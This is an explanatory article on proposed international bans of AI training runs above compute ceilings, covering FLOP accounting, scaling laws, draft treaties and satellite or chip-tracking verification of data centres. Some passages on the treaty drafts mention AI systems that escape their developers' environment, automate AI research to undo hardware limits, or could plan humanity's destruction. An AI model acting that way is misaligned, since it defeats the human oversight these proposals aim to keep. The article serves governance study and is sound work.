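# Banning AI training runs above a compute ceiling by international agreement

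## Training compute and what it means to prohibit it

A compute ceiling is a limit on how much arithmetic anyone may use to train a single AI model. Several draft international agreements would forbid every training run above such a limit. The limit is on compute because the most capable models have so far taken enormous amounts of it to build, and because computing on that scale needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of seeing.

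The models in question are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which are set by training. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The industry calls the computing this takes "compute".

### Counting the arithmetic

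The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures how much computing a training run used, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usually used in training. At that rate, one chip would take about 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would take less than two weeks. A ceiling on total FLOP therefore doesn't limit speed, and a slow cluster can still exceed it by running for long enough.

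Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of general text. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Both stages change the model's parameters, but inference, which means running the model to get outputs, does not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various thresholds, assumes that training the models that companies release takes 40 percent of all AI computing in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in the two years after. The rest goes to inference, research experiments and other work. On those assumptions, a ceiling on training runs would not restrict most AI computing.

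For pre-training there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter ought to change then costs about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active ones count.)

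For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s. If all of them had run throughout at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is fairly typical for a large run, training would have taken about 69 days. Inference needs only the first two of the six operations, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of one H100's rated output.

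The rule leaves out post-training and does not specify which computations count as a single run. A treaty would have to specify this, and the drafts do so in different ways.

### Why more compute has tended to give better models

The case for watching compute at all comes from scaling laws. To find one, researchers train a range of models, small to large, by the same method on the same kind of text. They record each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss turns out to fall along a smooth curve as parameters and tokens grow. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known version:

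L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

By the rule of six, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 2.13. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold raises compute a hundredfold and lowers the loss to 1.91. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.80. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that scaling can still remove. Other researchers have since estimated somewhat different constants, but the shape of the curve is the same.

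Those are steeply diminishing returns, but developers paid for the extra compute anyway because modest drops in loss have gone along with large gains in what models can do. Hooker (2024), who is sceptical of compute thresholds, grants in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that increasing size has been the most dependable way to improve a model, and adds that proposing a bigger model is less risky for a company than proposing an untried technique. Kumar and Manning put the growth in training compute at four to five times a year over the past decade.

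A scaling law's constants apply to one model design, one training method and one body of text. Changing any of these shifts the curve, so the same FLOP can produce a better model. As evidence, Hooker cites Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These comparisons overstate the point somewhat because they count parameters, not FLOP. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so by the rule of six it outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute.

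The curve also predicts loss, not the abilities that worry governments, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a pathogen. Hooker reviews past attempts to forecast specific abilities from scale and finds their record poor. So a given number of FLOP is decent evidence of how a model will compare with others built in the same way at about the same time, but much weaker evidence of what it will be able to do.

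### A ban, a reporting threshold and a presumption

Legislators have already written FLOP totals into law, though not as ceilings. A FLOP total can be a ceiling that nobody may train past. It can be a reporting threshold, above which a developer may go ahead but has to declare the run, obtain a licence or accept monitoring. Or it can be the point above which regulators presume that a model has some property that carries legal duties.

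The United States used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), companies that developed models above that figure, or showed an intention to, had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the security around the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which suggests that the same amount of compute can carry different risks in different kinds of model.

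The order set a separate reporting threshold for hardware. Anyone with a cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough links between its machines, had to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Section 4.2 of the order, which contained both figures, required companies to report but did not forbid a run or a cluster of any size.

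President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the letter to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The text of a later order, 14179, in the Federal Register (2025) already refers to 14110 as revoked, though some writers credit 14179 with the revocation.

California still uses the same number in Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained or are training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois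 have adopted similar arrangements, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which also describes California's.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume that it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also put a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and does not belong in the class.

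The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company could therefore lose the European market for neglecting its duties, but not for having trained past 10^25.

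The 10^25 threshold may change. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and the clause that lets the Commission change it.

The growing number of models above these thresholds creates pressure to update them. When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no deployed model had passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that by April 2025, two publicly available models had passed 10^26 and about 30 had passed 10^25. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. Under a reporting rule, this growth means more reports to review. For a ban at either threshold, drafters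 would have to decide what happens to models that people already use.

The choice of threshold also matters more for a ban than for a reporting requirement. Hooker complains that no policy has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. That is tolerable for a reporting threshold, because a bad choice wastes officials' time or lets some models through, and the regulator can adjust it. A ban could stop harmless research if the limit is too low, or leave dangerous training lawful if it is too high. If the ban is in a treaty, several governments have to agree before anybody can correct the limit. A ban also has to take effect before a run reaches the limit, whereas a developer can report a run after it ends. Somebody must therefore know the planned total in advance or keep count during the run.

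### What an agreement would have to name

An agreement to ban something must specify what it prohibits. If governments promised only to avoid "dangerous AI", each could declare its own systems safe. Inspectors would not know what to look for, and a state that suspected another of cheating would have no agreed test for proving it.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them or other nuclear explosive devices, but they keep the right to civilian nuclear power. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent thing to prohibit in AI.

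Governments are not close to an international agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the international proposals and places them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, including one for an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear treaty. In late November 2026 the EU was still looking for partners for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

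Compute is the leading candidate for a limit mostly because the alternatives are hard to measure. Ansari gives three reasons for preferring it to data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need facilities that use a lot of power, so others can detect them. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips. And FLOP can be counted, whereas an algorithm is an idea that can be sent by email, and a model's abilities become clear only through testing, after it has been trained.

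Developers can count their own FLOP, but Ansari finds that the American, European and British arrangements all rely on companies' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them. Inspectors and courts can partly make up for that within one country, but rival states would have to trust each other's figures.

Even a perfect count of training compute would only be a proxy for what people care about, which they cannot measure in time. Hooker invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Developers who face a ceiling have a strong incentive to look for capability that the count misses. Unlike a nuclear explosive device, which the parties to the nuclear treaty fear directly, a large amount of arithmetic is not itself what people fear about AI. This raises the question of whether a FLOP total can serve as the thing that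 states agree to give up.

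## The proposed ceilings and the reasons for their numbers

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the existing drafts of a compute ceiling. The ceilings they propose range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some drafts would ban only training above the ceiling, while others would also ban running a model trained above it, or even keeping a copy.

### What each draft would forbid

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI published a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Its parties would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially set at 10^24 FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

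The treaty would also bar parties from developing or using human-level AI, superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at nearly all mental tasks) or other highly dangerous AI, however little compute it took. A state could therefore break the treaty without passing the 10^24 ceiling, though its accusers would have no agreed measurement to prove it.

The ban on possession and use also covers models that already exist. The treaty makes no exception for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would be even harder to deal with, because Meta has published the model's parameters and nobody knows who has a copy.

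*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a companion policy paper, paired the cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at human level across all kinds of mental work.) Only this consortium could develop models above 10^24, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals. The treaty text omits this exemption and would instead set up an agency to research powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if there were compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

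A commenter in the online discussion *international treaty for global compute caps* calls exempting the consortium a very bad idea. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and this applies to an international body as much as to a company. The consortium shouldn't go past the threshold unless doing so is clearly safe, in which case countries would want to do it for their own projects too. This argument seems right about dangers that come from the model itself, but it is less convincing about haste, since a single consortium without rivals would have less reason to cut testing short. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation takes a middle position. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could go past 2.5 × 10^25.

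Another set of rules, posted online in 2023, would allow exceptions by vote. Above a "Frontier threshold", state or international inspectors would test the model during training and could pause the run. Above a higher "Horizon threshold", training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board found the developer's safety case convincing and the representatives of all the parties agreed. A model's compute total would include the compute used for any earlier model it was built on or learned from.

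*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in several drafts, the plan has a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and would require a licence from 10^25. It would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s) and require a licence from 10^17 (roughly 100 H100s). The 10^27 ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one Miotti had proposed earlier. But the plan relies less on its ceiling than the earlier proposal did, because it would separately ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment in which their developers run them.

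Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also chose 10^27 FLOP in *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Under this proposal, countries would limit the total compute behind any output of a model, counting both training and running the model. A second limit, of 10^20 FLOP/s, would apply to the speed at which an AI system runs. That is the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, enough for a system the size of Llama 3.1 405B to produce some 120 million tokens a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The duties would fall on those who build and host models, not on their users.

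Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how such a cap could begin. The American government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27, and would warn other countries that it might lift this pause if they did not take similar steps. Within about a year it would require companies to register runs above 10^25. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Training and deployment above either limit would stay illegal until countries agreed internationally to lift the cap.

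In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of hardware limits, chip tracking and export controls that would make training above a threshold practically impossible. They are less clear about whether their number, 10^25 FLOP, is a strict limit. They mention it as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals and add that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, which is what a reporting threshold does. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the proposal's strict limit. Since Koopmanschap worked on both papers, a strict limit is probably what was intended, but the figure looks more like an illustration than a worked-out choice.

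### The MIRI draft

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each party to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, both its own and those of anyone in its jurisdiction. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would give officials an estimate of the total FLOP and access to all the training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

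Models trained before the agreement would stay usable, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of these in mid-2025. Many have published parameters, so a ban on their use could not work. The draft instead limits changes to them by treating any further training of an old model as post-training, which has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. A company could still run Llama 3.1 405B, but could adjust it with only about a four-hundredth of the compute that Meta used to train it.

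The draft would let its technical body authorise runs above even the main ceiling for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that it judged safe. The United States and China would both sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and either could veto an exception.

The draft's main target is superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so the draft also uses the ceiling to establish intent, presuming that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits, without authorisation, is trying to build superintelligence. A state accused of cheating could therefore not defend itself by saying that its large model was harmless.

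| Draft | Training ban above | Oversight of training above | Limits on speed | Models above the ceiling at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP; possession and use also banned | 10^21 FLOP | None | At least GPT-4 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence from 10^17 | None known |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; deployment also banned | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reports from 10^18 | None |
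| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Not specified | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | About 30 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 50 to 100, which stay usable |

### Oversight in place of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold would trigger oversight, but not an automatic ban. Public bodies, mainly the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, and accredited auditors would examine the developers' security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it.

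A badly chosen number does less harm under this conditional treaty, or under a reporting rule, than under a ban. But the treaty then depends entirely on its tests, which Scholefield and colleagues report are immature. Small changes to a test's wording can change the result considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

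Under a ban, the United States and China would argue about whether a training run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, whereas under the conditional treaty they would argue about whether a model was too dangerous to keep developing. The institute that decided the second question might belong to the country building the model. People who propose ceilings accept a crude rule partly to avoid that dispute.

### Why the drafters chose compute

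MIRI would rather limit capability than compute, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives timing as the main objection. By the time anyone can test a finished model, a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. With a compute limit, an official could use the rule of six to estimate the pre-training total from the developer's plan and refuse permission before the run began.

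Another reason Al Ramiah and colleagues give for avoiding a ceiling based on capability tests is that testers look for dangers they have thought of. A limit on compute would also stop a large model whose danger nobody had anticipated. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI tried to combine the two approaches by including models with expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's in its threshold. PauseAI conceded that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the threshold might be hard to enforce.

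The treaty drafters also wanted a numerical limit because arms control agreements have often used them. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Governments can try to measure whether an explosion exceeded 150 kilotons, whereas they could argue indefinitely about what counts as a "large" test. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. Its limits on warships obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of them.

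People are also unlikely to exceed a compute ceiling by accident. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at its full rated speed, it would take about a week to reach MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24, so a hobbyist would not exceed the ceiling unknowingly. By contrast, a developer could easily break a capability limit by mistake if a model turned out better than expected.

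Finally, a training run costs more as it uses more operations (FLOP). MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion, so a ceiling at that level would affect only a handful of companies. Aguirre considers this a political advantage, because most firms and nearly all private users would never be affected. The advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper and smaller groups of chips can reach the same totals.

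Heim and Koessler gave many of these reasons earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They connect compute to risk in two ways. Many of the capabilities that come with larger runs have harmful uses, such as automated hacking, as well as useful ones. People also use and rely on capable models more, so a failure does more damage. They conclude that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve oversight, partly because outsiders can check the figure. How far outsiders can do so in practice is a separate question.

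According to Scholefield and colleagues, the alternatives to compute are harder to use as the basis for a ceiling. Model designs and training algorithms are hard to quantify, there is no standard measure of the quality of training data, and the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute.

However, Heim and Koessler were defending compute as an "initial filter" for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Such a filter can flag many harmless models because each one is reviewed afterwards, but a ban includes no such review. Even if compute is the best available filter, it may not be good enough to determine on its own what nobody may build. Aguirre acknowledges this limitation, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. MIRI also concedes that gains after pre-training are poorly understood and that there is still no settled method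 of counting compute.

MIRI's draft would also ban research into better AI methods, on the grounds that compute is a closer proxy for capability when methods don't change. If so, states that adopted the 10^24 ceiling without the research ban could not expect the same protection.

### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

No drafter claims to know how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. The proposed ceilings of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP differ mostly because they are meant to do different things.

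Aguirre proposes the ceiling as a last line of defence against runaway superintelligence. It was higher than the training compute of every model that existed in February 2025, so it would not have required anyone to withdraw a product. Aguirre accepts that such a cap is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. To deal with AGI, regulators would also license models in tiers, and developers of systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

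The ceiling in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent progress towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues don't trust regulators to manage training above it, because they argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human aims. Licensing runs above 10^24 FLOP would be of little use if no official could tell safe licence applications from dangerous ones. They want to stop before anyone reaches AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might find more efficient methods and so undo the limits on hardware.

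Aguirre and MIRI also disagree about how disruptive a first agreement can be. Aguirre's cap would have let companies train larger models for a while. MIRI's would require every frontier company to stop its main line of work on the day the agreement took effect. That makes MIRI's version much harder to win support for, even if it offers better protection.

Training runs soon outgrow even a high ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2025. If training compute has kept growing four to five times a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning report, the largest runs of late 2026 use 2 × 10^27 FLOP or more. This extrapolation suggests that the largest runs may already exceed the 10^27 ceilings. Aguirre's ceiling also forbids deployment, so it may now apply to models that people use, a problem Aguirre did not face in early 2025.

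### How low to set the line

MIRI aims to allow the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Scaling laws cannot be used to find that limit because they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities.

MIRI gives two further reasons for a lower ceiling. The first is that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. MIRI points out that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices to develop biological or chemical weapons. It also cites OpenAI's plan for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second reason is that MIRI imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years later, and on the estimate it cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. By then, a 10^24 FLOP run would be equivalent to a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP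 with the methods in use when MIRI wrote.

That is about the compute used to train two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues describe MIRI's ceiling as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), but it was also some 500 times below the largest runs of the time. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, so a ceiling meant to hold capability below the frontier had to be far below the compute the leaders used.

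MIRI compares the choice to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The analogy supports stopping early but does not show that 10^24 FLOP is the right ceiling, and MIRI calls that number a best guess which negotiators should revisit. MIRI also admits that even this ceiling is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, used with the methods available before the agreement, would not be enough for superintelligence.

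One reader of the draft thought the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was too strict, and the reasoning applies equally to the ceiling. At half its rated speed, such a cluster would need about 1,980 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far longer than any ban would last. The reader argued that runs of that size have already taken place without a catastrophe, so smaller ones should be allowed. The reader suggested a limit at which an unmonitored cluster would need 50 years to match the frontier, which would permit about 64 H100s even if methods became ten times more efficient.

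MIRI agrees with the factual premise, since it doesn't regard current frontier models as dangerous in the relevant sense. But the absence of a catastrophe is evidence only about those runs, using the methods available then. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would use up the reader's tenfold allowance in about two years and the whole 500-fold gap between MIRI's ceiling and the largest runs in less than six. The objection is therefore strongest if the research ban stops methods from improving, because experience would then show that runs of several times 10^24 were safe, and negotiators could raise the ceiling with some confidence. If methods kept improving despite the ban, negotiators would need most of the margin.

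Setting the ceiling too low is also easier to correct than setting it too high. The parties can raise a low ceiling later, having lost some years of better models while existing models stayed in use. They may discover that a ceiling was too high only after someone has trained a dangerous model. For someone who thinks a 10 percent chance of human extinction is realistic, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, this difference justifies a very low ceiling. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would mainly see the lost medicines and productivity, and calculations about FLOP would not settle their disagreement.

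A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wider margin against dangerous models than one of 10^26 or 10^27, but it is harder to police. MIRI notes that outsiders are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24, though it chose to give this consideration little weight.

### The political position in late 2026

None of these ceilings appears in the government or company commitments reported in autumn 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. These commitments concern how companies manage risk and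 do not limit the size of a training run.

The talks between the United States and China have produced even less detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said after meeting President Xi in November that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not specify any. In its account, the Chinese side spoke of keeping AI under human control.

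Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that many employees of the leading companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Neither company tied this to a number of FLOP. Delaying a release would not keep a training run under a ceiling, because the model would already have been trained.

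Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They proposed reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between states. The incident channel and the dialogue would fit that first stage. A ban on training runs would come much later, after the parties had a way to check each other's data centres.

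## What outsiders can observe of a training run

No instrument can read a training run's FLOP total from outside the building. Inspectors would have to infer it from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. Suppose each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half its rated speed for 8-bit numbers. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip then performs 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and 10,000 chips perform about 8 × 10^25. Dividing a compute ceiling by one chip's output over a given period gives the number of chips needed to reach the ceiling in that period.

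| Ceiling | H100s needed over 90 days | H100s needed over a year | Power for the 90-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 32 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 320 | 1.7 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 3,200 | 17 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 32,000 | 170 MW |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, and the power column scales that figure down. The chip counts depend on the assumed speed of each chip. If the developer used 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, each chip would deliver only 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the run would need two and a half times as many chips.

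An outside observer can estimate the number of chips at a site and look up their rated speed, but has little evidence about utilisation or how long the chips spent on any one job. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, puts this Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. These figures are based on satellite images, a model that converts visible cooling equipment into electrical power, regulatory filings, and Epoch AI's knowledge of which chips were available and how efficient they were.

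At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, the site could reach 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. The chips could be training one enormous model, training dozens of small ones or answering users' questions. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks that as speculative. It acknowledges, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. Outsiders can therefore estimate the most a site could have computed, but they may not be able to tell whether any training run exceeded the ceiling.

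### Finding the chips

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre outsiders can detect. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much harder.

Large sites are easier to recognise from above than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site gives off 10 MW of heat, and operators usually remove it with cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks unusual, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled machines of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre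 container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

A test with satellite images fits this account. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in such images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are very little evidence about small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this test alone. The test does show that people using public images can find sites above 10 MW. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller ones.

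Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten consider likely to be too low puts the number drawing more than 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for investigators to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses typically draw about that much too. Some large loads are also ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines run around the clock as well. The American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

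Investigators can also start from sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and left the rest under "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the proposed ceilings would allow. The unaccounted-for chips are probably scattered among many owners, but investigators cannot rule out from this count a hidden cluster large enough to exceed those ceilings.

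Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI builds the count from chip vendors' revenue, analysts' estimates and news reports, and does not record which country the chips are in. It counts chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. The "Other" category covers dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The sites that Epoch AI had located and documented held only 15 percent of the world's chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

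Training runs are harder to observe if a government wants to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A cluster of 100,000 could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Power would be the main obstacle to hiding a large training run. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve large electricity users, and that burying the lines would take a long time and would be visible too. They suggest inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody has converted them into data centres. But a government could generate the power on site. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few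 hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s.

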